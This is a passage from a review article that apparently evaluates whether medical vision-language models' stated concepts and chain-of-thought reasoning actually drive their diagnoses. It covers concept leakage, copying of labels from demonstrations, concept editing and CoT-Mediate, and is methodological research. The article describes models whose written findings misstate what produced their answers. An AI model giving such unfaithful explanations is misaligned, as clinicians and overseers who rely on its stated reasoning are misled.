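Part of the loss may come from listing concepts without the relations between them. Yamaguchi and Nishida's own method replaces single concepts with up to five relations, such as "pancake, is on, plate", each with an importance score that the LVLM assigns. Without using the image, the model computes a probability distribution for the next word from each relation. The method then multiplies these distributions, giving more weight to relations with higher scores. On GQA this raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy to 55.0%. On MMMU, a harder set of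 questions that requires more reasoning, Gemma3-12B scored 44.6% using relations and 38.3% answering directly. These are not medical tests, but a list of dermoscopic findings omits similar information. It records that a lesion has a veil and streaks, but not how much of the lesion the veil covers or whether the streaks lie on one side.

Leaving the image out of the last step also does not guarantee that the findings came before the answer, because the LVLM writes its relations after it has received the question. In one printed example, the question is what food is on the plate near the fork, and the relations already contain the word "pancake", so the final step only has to copy it. If a medical version asked an LVLM for "findings relevant to whether this is melanoma", a preliminary diagnosis could shape the list in the same way. CBVLM's fixed questions about one concept at a time make this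 less likely.

### Diagnoses from the two-step method

Patrício, Teixeira and Neves tested the two-step method on PH2, Derm7pt and HAM10000, three sets of dermoscopic images that each include melanomas and nevi. The choice of contrastive model made a large difference. With concepts from CLIP or BiomedCLIP, the language model often answered "nevus", so it missed many melanomas. Concepts from MONET and ExpLICD gave the best results.

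Without demonstrations, the best combinations beat the CBM's balanced accuracy by 8% on PH2, 1.5% on Derm7pt and 5% on HAM10000. All three used ExpLICD, with a medical language model (MMed) on PH2 and HAM10000 and a general one (Mistral-7B) on Derm7pt. The gain on Derm7pt is small, equivalent to finding about three more of the 101 melanomas in the test set if it is in percentage points. GPT-4 did not substantially outperform the smaller language models, which suggests that the quality of the concept list limits the result more than the language model does.

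They also skipped the concepts and compared each image directly with a phrase that names a diagnosis, such as "This is a dermoscopic image of melanoma". They report that accuracy was lower this way, and that CBI-VLM was the most accurate of the five contrastive models on most datasets because its fine-tuning had tied images to diagnosis labels. The result supports using concepts, but skipping them also removed the language model, so the lower accuracy could come from either change or both.

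Adding demonstrations to the prompt improved balanced accuracy on two of the three datasets. With one demonstration, balanced accuracy on PH2 reached 83.6% with Mistral and 85.1% with MMed, well above the scores without any. It took four demonstrations with Mistral and eight with MMed to improve results on Derm7pt. On HAM10000, sensitivity rose but balanced accuracy did not. The PH2 scores are the least certain of the three because each test fold has only 40 images, 6 to 12 of them melanomas.

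### CBVLM against trained models

Patrício, Rio-Torto and colleagues compared CBVLM's diagnoses with those of the CBM, CLAT and three kinds of black-box model, which predict the diagnosis directly from the image. They fine-tuned two standard image networks, ResNet50 and ViT Base, on each dataset. The task-specific models come from earlier papers on each dataset. Each cell gives balanced accuracy followed by F1, and a dash marks a missing value.

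| Dataset | CBM | CLAT | ResNet50 | ViT Base | Task-specific | CBVLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derm7pt | 74.01 / 75.66 | 79.67 / 82.98 | 75.33 / 80.76 | 82.26 / 82.04 | 83.20 / – | 85.35 / 83.08 |
| SkinCon | 49.97 / 46.51 | 68.21 / 86.76 | 73.98 / 81.49 | 80.25 / 85.85 | – / 77.80 | 85.61 / 86.21 |
| CORDA | 70.75 / 70.98 | 75.64 / 77.96 | 73.17 / 73.28 | 78.03 / 77.63 | 80.00 / – | 77.68 / 78.23 |
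| DDR | 23.62 / 21.25 | 78.87 / 72.81 | 33.70 / 57.00 | 39.09 / 59.37 | – / 83.38 | 66.65 / 84.38 |

CBVLM performs well given that its models were not trained on the task. It has the highest balanced accuracy on both skin datasets. On CORDA, it scores slightly below ViT Base and 2.3 points below the task-specific model.

The largest F1 gains over the CBM, 39.7 points on SkinCon and 63.1 points on DDR, are on the two datasets where the CBM was at or near chance. The gains on Derm7pt and CORDA are 7.4 and 7.3 points. ResNet50 and ViT Base also did badly on DDR, perhaps because its training set has only 817 images for five grades.

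CLAT, the retinal model, is a more useful comparison on DDR. A screening service that needs to recognise the rarer, more serious grades would have reason to prefer it for its higher balanced accuracy. On the other three datasets, the researchers had to replace CLAT's retinal text vectors with ones from MedImageInsight, so CLAT was used outside its specialty. It still has a slightly higher F1 than CBVLM on SkinCon.

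CBVLM's diagnosis scores, like its concept scores, are the best of up to 48 combinations, and the researchers do not describe using a validation set to choose among them. A balanced accuracy of 85% on Derm7pt has a standard error of about 2 points. If ten combinations were equally good and their errors were independent, the best of them would score about 3 points too high by luck. The errors are not independent, because every combination is tested on the same images, so the effect is probably smaller. But on Derm7pt, CBVLM leads the task-specific model by only 2.2 points and ViT Base by only 3.1. A fair test would choose the combination on Derm7pt's 161 validation images and then run it once on the test set.

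### Leakage

Leakage is information that reaches the diagnosis by a route other than the stated concepts. An image in the diagnosis prompt is the most obvious route. Information can also leak through the concept values themselves, when a value called "veil" contains more information about the diagnosis than a real veil would.

Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, measure this with mutual information, I(a; b), which is the amount by which knowing a reduces the uncertainty about b. The uncertainty about the diagnosis y is its entropy, H(y). For concept i, with true value cᵢ and predicted value ĉᵢ, task leakage is

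CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y)).

Suppose a set of lesions is half melanomas and half nevi, so H(y) is 1 bit. Dermatologists find a veil in 40% of the melanomas and 10% of the nevi, which gives I(c; y) = 0.09 bits. A model reports a veil in 70% of the melanomas and 5% of the nevi, which gives I(ĉ; y) = 0.37 bits. Task leakage is then 0.28. The model's "veil" predicts the diagnosis better than a real veil does, presumably because the model reports one whenever a lesion looks malignant. Using this value will make the diagnosis more accurate, but the explanation will include veils that are not there.

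Concepts can also carry information about one another. Moreau and colleagues define inter-concept leakage for a pair of concepts as

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ)] / √(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ))).

Inter-concept leakage is high if, for example, a model predicts veils and streaks together much more often than they occur together. In the experiments, concepts with high task leakage also tended to have high inter-concept leakage, and poorly detected concepts had more task leakage than the rest.

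The main test used news articles with photographs, which a trained CBM had to sort into sports, music, food and technology. A standard CBM was right 98.1% of the time, against 98.5% for a model without a bottleneck. Early in training, however, the scores for "athletic performance" differed clearly between music, food and technology articles, although the concept should have little to do with any of those topics. Adding a penalty for leakage to the training objective reduced average task leakage from 0.279 to 0.075, while accuracy fell only from 98.18% to 97.97%. The leaked information therefore contributed little to accuracy on this task. This result is weaker because the "true" concept values were similarity scores from other models rather than human labels.

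A frozen LVLM cannot benefit from such a penalty, but a developer can still measure the model's leakage on any set of images labelled with both concepts and diagnosis. Derm7pt has both kinds of label, although Patrício, Rio-Torto and colleagues do not report a leakage measure.

The number and precision of the concept values limit how much information can leak. Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, describe an extreme case from earlier work, in which a linear classifier reached high accuracy on concept scores that were random mixtures of the image features. For example, an image network might produce two features, u and v, of which only u matters for the diagnosis. If the score named "veil" is 2u + v and the score named "streaks" is u + v, neither has anything to do with its name, but a linear classifier can still recover u by subtracting "streaks" from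 "veil". This works fully only when there are about as many concepts as useful image features, so a bottleneck of five concepts is fairly safe, but one with hundreds of automatically generated concepts is not.

Turning scores into words further limits the information that each concept can pass to the diagnosis, because "present" or "absent" carries at most one bit. However, a concept's wording can still imply the diagnosis, as with the ExpLICD phrase that amounts to a description of a textbook melanoma.

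A concept list that leaves out something important also makes leakage more likely, since a model that does well must get the missing information from outside the concepts. This may have happened on DDR, where none of CBVLM's four retinal concepts describes the new blood vessels that define proliferative diabetic retinopathy, the most advanced grade. A system that recognised only three of the five grades would have a balanced accuracy of at most 60%. CBVLM scored 66.7%, so it must have recognised some images in at least four grades. The four concepts alone might allow this, because their combinations differ somewhat between grades, but the images or the demonstrations may also have helped.

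### Copying the diagnosis of similar images

Demonstrations allow the image to influence the diagnosis independently of the stated concepts, even if the final step never receives the image. In CBVLM's second stage, each demonstration contains the true concepts and true diagnosis of a training image that MedImageInsight has selected for its similarity to the new one. The new image therefore affects which demonstrations appear in the prompt. The same happens in the two-step method when it uses demonstrations, which are selected with ExpLICD's image encoder.

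The following invented prompt has four demonstrations.

| Lesion | Network | Streaks | Dots and globules | Veil | Regression | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour 1 | Atypical | Irregular | Irregular | Present | Absent | Melanoma |
| Neighbour 2 | Atypical | Absent | Irregular | Absent | Present | Melanoma |
| Neighbour 3 | Typical | Absent | Regular | Absent | Absent | Nevus |
| Neighbour 4 | Atypical | Irregular | Irregular | Absent | Absent | Melanoma |
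| New lesion | Typical | Absent | Regular | Absent | Absent | ? |

A model that uses the concepts should answer "nevus", since the new lesion has the same findings as neighbour 3 and none that suggest melanoma, whereas a model that copies the most common diagnosis will answer "melanoma". If the concept stage missed the findings and the lesion is in fact a melanoma, the copying model gains accuracy by ignoring the explanation. In most cases the findings and the neighbours point to the same diagnosis, so accuracy alone cannot distinguish the two models.

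Copying could also be accurate enough to explain the published scores. Suppose each neighbour has a 75% chance of sharing the new lesion's diagnosis, independently of the others. At least three of the four will share it 74% of the time (0.75⁴ + 4 × 0.75³ × 0.25). Exactly two will share it another 21% of the time, and a guess will be right in half of those cases. The vote is therefore correct about 84% of the time, close to CBVLM's 85.35% on Derm7pt. Real neighbours are not independent, since an unusual melanoma may have four nevi around it, so the encoder would have to pick neighbours that match somewhat more than 75% of the time to reach the same score.

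General-purpose models appear to copy in this way. *What Makes Multimodal In-Context Learning Work?* (2024) compares models that received 16 similar demonstrations with a simple vote over those demonstrations' labels. In classification, the two had similar accuracy. Making every label equally common among the demonstrations reduced the accuracy of both, as expected if the models were relying on the most common label. Voting was not enough for captioning or answering open questions about images, but CBVLM's diagnosis is a classification task with a short list of options.

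How general the problem is remains contested, according to *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026). The paper cites several studies in which most of the benefit of demonstrations came from text, prompt format or copied labels. It also cites a study in which models learned unfamiliar tasks from demonstrations, but argues that some of those tasks, such as flipping the answer labels, could be learned without using the images.

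Several of CBVLM's results are consistent with the model copying diagnoses from its demonstrations. On Derm7pt it detects concepts less well than the CBM, but its balanced accuracy for the diagnosis is 11 points higher. If the diagnosis came only from the concepts, worse concept detection would normally make it less accurate. However, an LVLM might combine the concepts better than the CBM's linear layer does. CLAT also detects concepts less well but diagnoses better than the CBM on this dataset, and it uses no demonstrations, so copying is not the only possible explanation for this pattern.

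CheXagent, a chest X-ray model, gives the best diagnoses on Derm7pt as well as the best concepts. It may be copying labels from the demonstrations, which requires no knowledge of moles. Without demonstrations, the medical LVLMs mostly diagnosed less well than the general LVLMs. With demonstrations, their average F1 was higher on all four datasets, by 25.7 points on Derm7pt. Patrício, Rio-Torto and colleagues attribute this to medical knowledge and better image encoders. But those advantages should also have helped without demonstrations, so part of the gain may come from the labels in the demonstrations.

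The researchers also tested choosing demonstrations by their concepts. From the 200 training images most similar to the new one, they selected those whose concepts best matched its predicted concepts. If the LVLM diagnosed from concepts, these examples should have been especially helpful, but diagnosis was consistently worse than with the most similar images. This fits copying, but the predicted concepts contain errors and would sometimes have led to the wrong examples. The researchers suggest that the selection method is poorly suited to concept lists because many different images have the same list.

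### The missing controls

Patrício, Rio-Torto and colleagues compared diagnosis with and without concepts, and they report that concepts improved both balanced accuracy and F1. But they made this comparison only without demonstrations in the prompt, while all four CBVLM results in the table above used two or four. The improvement is weak evidence about those results, because the model can copy labels only when the prompt contains demonstrations. The prompts with concepts also described each concept, and some descriptions mention diseases, so the descriptions may account for part of the improvement.

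Three further experiments would help to separate the influence of the concepts from that of the neighbours' labels. None of them needs new annotation.

| Control | If the concepts drive the diagnosis | If the neighbours' labels drive it |
|---|---|---|
| Take a vote over the same neighbours' diagnoses, without an LVLM | The vote is clearly less accurate than CBVLM | The vote is about as accurate |
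| Keep the demonstrations but remove all concepts from the prompt | Accuracy falls | Accuracy hardly changes |
| Exchange the concept lists of the test images at random, keeping each image's demonstrations | Accuracy falls sharply | Accuracy hardly changes |

The vote takes the least computation, since the retrieval step has already found the neighbours, and the developer should report it next to any result that uses similar images as demonstrations. Similar accuracy for the vote and CBVLM would not by itself prove copying, because two methods can have the same accuracy and make different mistakes. The developer should therefore also count how often the model follows the findings and how often it follows the majority label when the two disagree, as they do in the invented prompt.

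Removing the concepts requires care because it is unclear whether CBVLM's diagnosis prompt includes the image. If it does, the model can still use the image after the concepts are removed, so stable accuracy could come from the image or from the labels. If it does not, the only information left about the new lesion is which neighbours the encoder chose.

A developer could also use two melanomas and two nevi as demonstrations for every lesion, so that the model has no majority label to copy. The researchers tried one random example per class, but only for concept detection. Balanced demonstrations might lower diagnostic accuracy, as they did for the general models in *What Makes Multimodal In-Context Learning Work?*. The size of the drop would indicate how much the system had depended on the majority label.

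A system that relies on similar lesions may still be useful in a clinic. If the vote among their diagnoses explains its accuracy, the developer could show the dermatologist the four similar lesions and their confirmed diagnoses, which would describe the basis of the answer better than a list of findings.

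## Changing the stated concepts to see whether the answer follows

The simplest test of concept grounding is to change one stated concept, rerun the diagnosis and see whether the answer changes. The tester keeps everything else the same, including the demonstrations and the image, if the diagnostic step receives one.

### Flipping one concept

Suppose a system lists an atypical network, irregular streaks, regular dots and globules, no veil and no regression structures, and then outputs "melanoma". On the seven-point checklist, the atypical network scores two points and the irregular streaks one, for a total of three, the minimum for a suspicious lesion. If we treat "suspicious" as melanoma, the checklist gives an expected answer for every change to the list. The results in the last column are invented.

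| Change to the list | Points | Expected answer | System's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | Melanoma | Melanoma |
| Network becomes typical | 1 | Nevus | Nevus |
| Streaks become absent | 2 | Nevus | Melanoma |
| Veil becomes present | 5 | Melanoma | Melanoma |

The second row shows that the diagnosis depends on the pigment network. The third could mean that the system ignores streaks, or that it treats an atypical pigment network as sufficient for melanoma, in which case streaks could still matter for other lesions. A single flip can't distinguish these explanations, so the tester has to repeat it on other concept lists.

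The tester can try every possible list of Derm7pt's five concepts, because there are only 108. Among these, 432 pairs of lists differ in exactly one concept, and 108 of those pairs differ only in the streaks. If the two lists in each of these 108 pairs lead to the same diagnosis, streaks have no influence on it, and the explanation should not give them as a reason.

The tester also needs a control, because a language model's answer can change for trivial reasons. One control is to list the same findings in a different order, which should leave the diagnosis unchanged. If reordering changes the diagnosis for 5% of lists and removing the streaks changes it for 6%, that is very little evidence that the diagnosis depends on the streaks.

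### Replacing every concept with the correct one

Patrício, Teixeira and Neves replaced all of MONET's concepts with the datasets' own labels to simulate a clinician who corrects every mistake. The table gives balanced accuracy without demonstrations, before and after the replacement.

| Dataset | MMed, predicted | MMed, corrected | Mistral, predicted | Mistral, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PH2 | 64.33 | 75.27 | 67.24 | 73.43 |
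| Derm7pt | 60.54 | 81.09 | 67.91 | 72.56 |
| HAM10000 | 61.00 | 80.00 | 53.50 | 58.00 |

All six scores rose by 4.5 to 20.6 points, so the diagnosis depends on the concepts. This was certain in advance because the prompt contained no other information about the lesion. The test would be more informative for a system that also receives the image or demonstrations.

Given the same correct labels for HAM10000, MMed scored 80% and Mistral only 58%, so Mistral used them poorly. Mistral did better on all three datasets with ExpLICD's predicted phrases (77.4%, 79.1% and 75.5%) than with the correct labels. This may be because ExpLICD's phrases also cover colour, border and symmetry, and some come close to naming the diagnosis. A language model can therefore classify more accurately from a partly wrong list of concepts in one vocabulary than from a correct list in another.

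A developer could separate the effect of correcting errors from the effect of changing the vocabulary by translating MONET's predictions into the datasets' terms and running the diagnosis on the translated predictions before correcting the errors.

A gain after correction does not show where the original concepts came from. Correcting the findings of System A in the invented hospital would improve its diagnoses, even though the original findings came from purple ink. The gain tends to be larger when the original concepts are worse, and a concept stage that picked findings at random would leave the most room for improvement. A gain of 20 points on Derm7pt suggests that MMed uses the concepts it is given, but it is also a reason to distrust the uncorrected explanations.

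### Corrections that make the diagnosis worse

Correcting concepts can also lower accuracy. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) trained CBMs to sort pictures of fictional robots into two types. They wrote the rule that determines a robot's type from its body parts, so they could trace each failure to its cause.

When the CBM learned from correctly labelled concepts that were all part of the rule, correcting every concept prediction raised its accuracy from 84.5% to 92.0%. An ordinary network that predicted type directly from pixels scored 88%. When CLIP had labelled the training concepts instead, replacing every concept prediction reduced accuracy from 71.9% to 53.6%, which is close to guessing.

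To find out why, Skirzyński and colleagues gave the model its own concept predictions back, rounded to "present" or "absent". Rounding corrected no errors, but accuracy still fell by a similar amount. The model had been relying on extra information in the exact scores, which any replacement removed. This reliance is a form of leakage. They saw the same drop on two real datasets.

The two-step method turns its scores into words before the diagnosis, so it can't lose accuracy in this way. The control is still worth copying. Before correcting the system's findings, a developer can put them unchanged into the format used for corrections and check that the diagnosis stays the same.

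On the robots, the benefit of corrections also depended on who made them. A simulated expert who was right about each concept 80% of the time raised the first CBM's accuracy to 88.6% by correcting at most one uncertain concept per robot, but only to 86.0% by going through all of them, because the expert then had more chances to overwrite a correct prediction with a wrong one. A language model with about the same overall accuracy as the expert achieved only 11% of the gain from perfect corrections, compared with the expert's 42%, because its mistakes were concentrated on the concept that most often needed correcting. The two-step study assumed a clinician who always agrees with the dataset's labels, so its gains are probably larger than they would be in a clinic.

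### Editing a chain of thought

An LVLM often writes its findings as a few sentences of reasoning instead of a list. A tester can edit these sentences too, although free text has no fixed set of values to flip. The approach comes from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which ran four tests on a text-only language model using eight sets of multiple-choice questions.

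| Test | What changes | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| Early answering | The reasoning stops partway | Whether the answer was already settled |
| Adding mistakes | One sentence becomes wrong, and the model writes the rest again | Whether the answer depends on the content |
| Paraphrasing | The opening sentences get new wording | Whether the exact wording carries hidden information |
| Filler tokens | Dots replace the reasoning | Whether extra computation alone improves the answer |

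The reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. The model already answered 82% to 96% of those science questions correctly without reasoning. Replacing the reasoning with dots did not improve accuracy, and paraphrasing it made little difference. On seven of the eight tasks, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after reasoning more often than one with 175 billion. By analogy, a strong diagnostic model might depend least on its written findings in easy cases, where the findings look most convincing.

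Lanham and colleagues paraphrased only the beginning of the reasoning because the end almost always states the answer. A model that receives the whole text can copy that answer, so the test would not show whether the earlier steps mattered. The medical version of the test has the same problem.

### How CoT-Mediate works

*Position, Not Provenance* (Bhowal and Mahanta, 2026) introduced CoT-Mediate, which edits one clinical detail in a medical large vision-language model's own reasoning and checks whether the answer changes to match the edit.

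1. The LVLM receives an image and a question, writes its reasoning and answers. It might write that the heart appears enlarged and answer "yes" to a question about whether it is.
2. A second model, GPT-4o-mini, receives the question and the reasoning but not the image. It changes one detail, for example from "enlarged" to "normal in size", and states which answer a reader of the edited text would give. This is the implied answer, here "no".
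3. GPT-4o-mini also rewords the original reasoning without changing any clinical fact. This is the paraphrase control.
4. The tester gives the LVLM the image and question again with the original, reworded or edited reasoning, and records each answer.

Checking whether the model gives the answer implied by the edited concepts is a stricter test than checking whether its answer changed at all. A model that answered at random would often change its answer, but it would not reliably change it to the implied one when a question has several possible answers. Yes/no questions have only one other answer, so for them the implied answer mainly helps select edits that should change the model's answer.

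The tester can insert the edited reasoning in two ways. In re-prompting, the tester puts it in the prompt under the heading "Evidence" and instructs the model to base its answer only on that text. In prefix-forcing, the tester repeats the original prompt and starts the model's reply with the edited reasoning and a marker that opens the answer. The model then generates only the answer, as if it had written the reasoning itself. Prefix-forcing requires control over the start of the reply, which is one reason to use open-weight models.

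The score counts only eligible questions, for which the implied answer differs from the baseline. The baseline is the model's answer when it receives its original reasoning by the same route. Each eligible question has one of three outcomes: the model gives the implied answer, keeps its baseline answer, or gives some other answer. The mediation faithfulness score (MFS) is

MFS = (questions with the implied answer) / (eligible questions).

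LLaVA-Med with re-prompting was scored on 463 eligible questions. The published percentages correspond to 154 answers that matched the one implied by the changed concepts, 295 that stayed the same and 14 that did neither, so the score is 154/463, or 33.3%. Nearly all of the 14 came from questions that offer a choice other than yes or no, such as whether an abnormality is brighter or darker than its surroundings.

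### The two ways of inserting an edit give different scores

Bhowal and Mahanta tested LLaVA-Med (7 billion parameters) and MedGemma (4 billion) on 1,000 questions each from VQA-RAD, a set of clinicians' questions about X-rays, CT and MRI scans. The main results use the roughly 500 questions per model that have a fixed choice of answers.

| | LLaVA-Med, re-prompting | LLaVA-Med, prefix-forcing | MedGemma, re-prompting | MedGemma, prefix-forcing |
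|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible questions | 463 | 479 | 388 | 406 |
| Gave the implied answer (MFS) | 33.3% | 73.5% | 55.9% | 61.6% |
| Kept the baseline answer | 63.7% | 23.8% | 44.1% | 38.4% |
| Changed answer after a paraphrase | 1.7% | 3.3% | 2.8% | 0.5% |

Paraphrases changed very few answers, so the models were responding to the clinical content of the edits, not the new wording. LLaVA-Med appears to ignore its reasoning most of the time with re-prompting but to use it most of the time with prefix-forcing. Among the 460 questions eligible under both methods, its answer followed the edit only with prefix-forcing on 190 and only with re-prompting on 7, a difference of 39.8 percentage points. For MedGemma, the counts were 42 and 24 out of 364, a difference of 4.9 points with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 9.3.

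Bhowal and Mahanta consider prefix-forcing the stronger causal test and treat a re-prompting score as a lower bound. They argue that when a claim is labelled as evidence, the model can weigh it against the image, but it has no reason to treat the beginning of its own reply as someone else's opinion. Prefix-forcing is also closer to normal use, in which the answer comes after the model's own text. Re-prompting gave the lower overall score for both models, but MedGemma followed edits to location, severity and diagnosis more often with re-prompting than with prefix-forcing.

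Prefix-forcing may also exaggerate the role of reasoning. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) finds that text building towards a conclusion pushes a model to give that conclusion, even if the text never states it explicitly. Some of the 73.5% could therefore reflect the model's general tendency to continue text consistently. The forced format was also unusual for LLaVA-Med, which writes plain prose without the markers that the test puts around its reasoning. If its original replies gave the answer before the justification, the justification could not have produced the answer.

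The reasoning was short, averaging 10.7 words for LLaVA-Med and 29.5 for MedGemma. If the question is whether the heart is enlarged, and the whole chain of thought is that the heart appears enlarged, the model only has to turn that statement into "yes". Lanham and colleagues avoided this copying problem by leaving the end of the reasoning out of their paraphrases. We can learn little from these results about cases that require an inference, such as getting from a veil and irregular streaks to melanoma.

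### Which edits the models followed

The scores vary widely with the kind of detail that GPT-4o-mini changed.

| Edited detail | LLaVA-Med, re-prompting | LLaVA-Med, prefix-forcing | MedGemma, re-prompting | MedGemma, prefix-forcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presence or absence | 42.4% | 86.0% | 71.9% | 74.3% |
| Size | 17.5% | 72.5% | 44.8% | 63.5% |
| Diagnosis | 23.1% | 65.4% | 66.7% | 56.2% |
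| Location | 28.6% | 54.5% | 47.2% | 42.1% |
| Density | 23.5% | 47.1% | 36.7% | 38.5% |
| Left or right | 3.4% | 17.2% | 26.3% | 47.4% |

Edits to presence or absence correspond most directly to a "yes" or "no" answer. They make up 59% of LLaVA-Med's eligible questions with prefix-forcing and raise its overall score considerably. The diagnosis row matters more for concept-based explanations, but each of its scores is based on only 16 to 26 questions.

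Left-right edits had the lowest scores for LLaVA-Med by both routes and for MedGemma with re-prompting. With prefix-forcing, MedGemma's answers followed edits to density and location even less, contrary to Bhowal and Mahanta's description of left-right edits as the least followed throughout. LLaVA-Med's two scores correspond to one and five questions out of 29, so they are imprecise, but rates this low are still worrying because operating on the wrong side can harm patients.

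The low scores have at least two possible explanations. The models may represent left and right poorly, as Bhowal and Mahanta suggest, or some of the implied answers may be wrong. Moving an effusion from the left lung to the right changes the answer to "Is there an effusion on the left?" but not to "Is there an effusion?" A model that correctly kept its answer to the second question would lose a point if GPT-4o-mini had wrongly marked that answer as one that should change. A radiologist could check the implied answers to all 29 questions in an afternoon.

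### Removing the image and changing the source

Bhowal and Mahanta repeated the re-prompting test with a plain grey image in place of the original to see how much the original had kept the models from following the text. The share of answers that changed rose from 36.3% to 38.7% for LLaVA-Med and from 55.9% to 68.3% for MedGemma. Removing the original image therefore made both models rely more on the text, but only slightly for LLaVA-Med.

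LLaVA-Med kept its baseline answer 61.3% of the time when it had no image and was instructed to use only the text. An unchanged answer is usually taken to mean that the model used the image and ignored the text, but the image can't explain these answers. They might come from a tendency to answer certain questions with "yes", from parts of the reasoning that the edit didn't change, or from mistakes in the implied answers.

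When MedGemma was not instructed to rely on the text, the share of changed answers fell from 55.9% to 46.9%, so the instruction accounted for about a sixth of the model's apparent use of the reasoning. Removing the instruction made no significant difference for LLaVA-Med.

Bhowal and Mahanta then left out the instruction and attributed the same edited text to four different sources. The table shows the share of answers that changed.

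| Heading above the text | LLaVA-Med | MedGemma |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 38.0% | 46.9% |
| Your own earlier finding | 18.4% | 45.9% |
| A senior radiologist's note | 26.8% | 46.1% |
| A medical student's note | 25.3% | 42.5% |

MedGemma changed its answer slightly less often when the text was attributed to a student than when it was attributed to a senior radiologist. LLaVA-Med changed its answer equally often for both, but only half as often when the heading called the text its own earlier finding as when the heading was "Evidence". Under the earlier-finding heading, it gave the implied answer only 16.0% of the time, compared with 73.5% when the same text was placed at the start of its reply. Developers therefore can't test how a model uses its own reasoning by telling it that the reasoning is its own. The same applies to a chat system that reminds a model of what it "previously found".

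### Whether the text did drive the answer

If editing a model's stated concepts changes its answer, then text in that position can affect the answer, but the original text may not have produced the original answer. Suppose a model is asked whether an X-ray shows an enlarged heart and would answer "yes" from the image alone. It first writes that the heart is enlarged, then answers "yes". If the tester changes that sentence to say the heart is normal, the model may answer "no", even though its original sentence had made no difference.

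CoT-Mediate compares the model's answer for an image when it is given the original reasoning with its answer when it is given the edited reasoning. To find out whether the original reasoning mattered, the tester also has to compare the first answer with the model's answer for the same image without reasoning.

Bhowal and Mahanta's control conditions include a version of this comparison. Given only the image, LLaVA-Med gave the same answer as it did with its original reasoning supplied as evidence on 89.5% of its eligible questions, and MedGemma did so on 82.0% of its own. The reasoning may still have contributed, since the image and the text may each have been enough to produce the answer. But these results are hard to reconcile with the claim that LLaVA-Med's reasoning is "load-bearing" on nearly three quarters of the questions, if "load-bearing" means the answer would have been different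 without the reasoning.

CoT-Mediate seems to have no published replication or critique yet, but other studies show the same gap between how much inserted text can affect a model's answer and how much the model's own text contributes. *Think Before You Locate* (2026) tests a model that writes reasoning before marking a region in a medical image. Skipping the reasoning lowered the model's score from 74.96 to 72.03, while inserting reasoning from an unrelated task lowered it to 62.77, a drop about four times as large.

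The model may also settle on its answer early. *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) finds that models often give their final answer the highest probability before the reasoning begins or within its first few steps. For medical questions, *Better Eyes, Better Thoughts* (2026) reports that chain of thought often lowers accuracy compared with answering directly.

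In *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026) ran a similar pair of tests on everyday images. They added a misleading caption to the prompt or a misleading opening to the model's reasoning, then let the model continue reasoning before it answered. Both changes reduced accuracy substantially in five open models. When a model still answered correctly after a misleading opening, its reasoning often supported the wrong answer, so in those cases the correct answer must not have come from the stated reasoning. Suppressing the reasoning changed accuracy by less than 2.5 points in 23 of 25 comparisons.

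A high CoT-Mediate score may not be desirable, because an edit usually makes the reasoning contradict the image, and the score rises when the model follows the false text. MedGemma's accuracy on yes/no questions fell from 71.8% to 47.6% when it received edited reasoning as evidence. *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) treats this behaviour as a fault to repair, because the image may still support the correct answer when the text is wrong. A hospital might well prefer a model that detects the contradiction, but that model's written findings would not fully explain its answer. A pipeline that passes only a list of findings to the diagnostic step avoids this ambiguity but has no protection against a wrong list.

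Even a complete set of comparisons would describe only the model's inputs and outputs. Such tests reveal a model's internal computation only indirectly, as Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*.

### How far the CoT-Mediate results extend

Two models of 4 and 7 billion parameters, tested on one dataset, are a narrow basis for conclusions about medical LVLMs. Bhowal and Mahanta ran LLaVA-Med in a compressed 4-bit version, and it initially answered only 57.2% of the yes/no questions correctly, compared with 80.8% for MedGemma. A model that gets little from the image has less information to weigh against the text. VQA-RAD also has only about 315 images, so many questions share an image. The published confidence intervals treat the questions as independent, so they are probably somewhat too narrow.

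The larger weakness is that GPT-4o-mini wrote the edits, judged whether they were valid and supplied the implied answers, and no clinician checked any of this. Bhowal and Mahanta argue that its errors largely cancel out in the comparison between the two ways of inserting text, because both use the same edits. That is reasonable for the difference of 39.8 points, but the errors could still distort the individual scores and the comparison between kinds of detail.

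One of the automatic checks also conflicts with the aim of changing a single detail. It requires the edit's word overlap with the original to be below 0.75, where overlap is the number of shared words divided by the number of distinct words across both texts. Replacing one word in a sentence of ten distinct words gives an overlap of 9/11, or 0.82, which is too high. If three attempts fail, the procedure keeps the edit with the least overlap. The average overlaps were 0.76 and 0.86, so many edits must have missed the limit, and some that met it may have changed more wording than necessary. The paraphrase control suggests that extra rewording does little harm if the other clinical facts stay the same.

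## Checking whether the explanation names what moved the answer

A tester can edit a model's stated findings to see whether its answer follows them, or change the input in a way that shifts the answer and then check whether the explanation mentions the change. Suppose a model answers that a chest X-ray shows no pleural effusion (fluid around the lung). The tester adds a sentence to the prompt in which another radiologist suggests there is an effusion, and the model now answers "yes". If the new explanation describes fluid at the base of the lung but leaves out the radiologist's opinion, it gives the reader a false account of why the answer is "yes".

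Faithfulness is hard to test because nobody normally knows what produced an answer. The planted sentence, or cue, gives the tester one known cause. The test needs only the model's replies, so it also works on commercial models whose weights are secret. Like concept editing, it needs a control for answers that change for trivial reasons.

### Planted cues in chest X-rays

Moll, Graf and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Faithfulness in Medical Vision-Language Models using Multimodal Perturbations*, ran this test on six models. They started with 1,000 expert-annotated chest X-rays. A board-certified radiologist wrote 32 questions, and the correct answers came from applying fixed rules to the annotations. The questions cover whether a finding such as pulmonary congestion is present, how severe an effusion is, which lung has worse opacities, and where a catheter lies.

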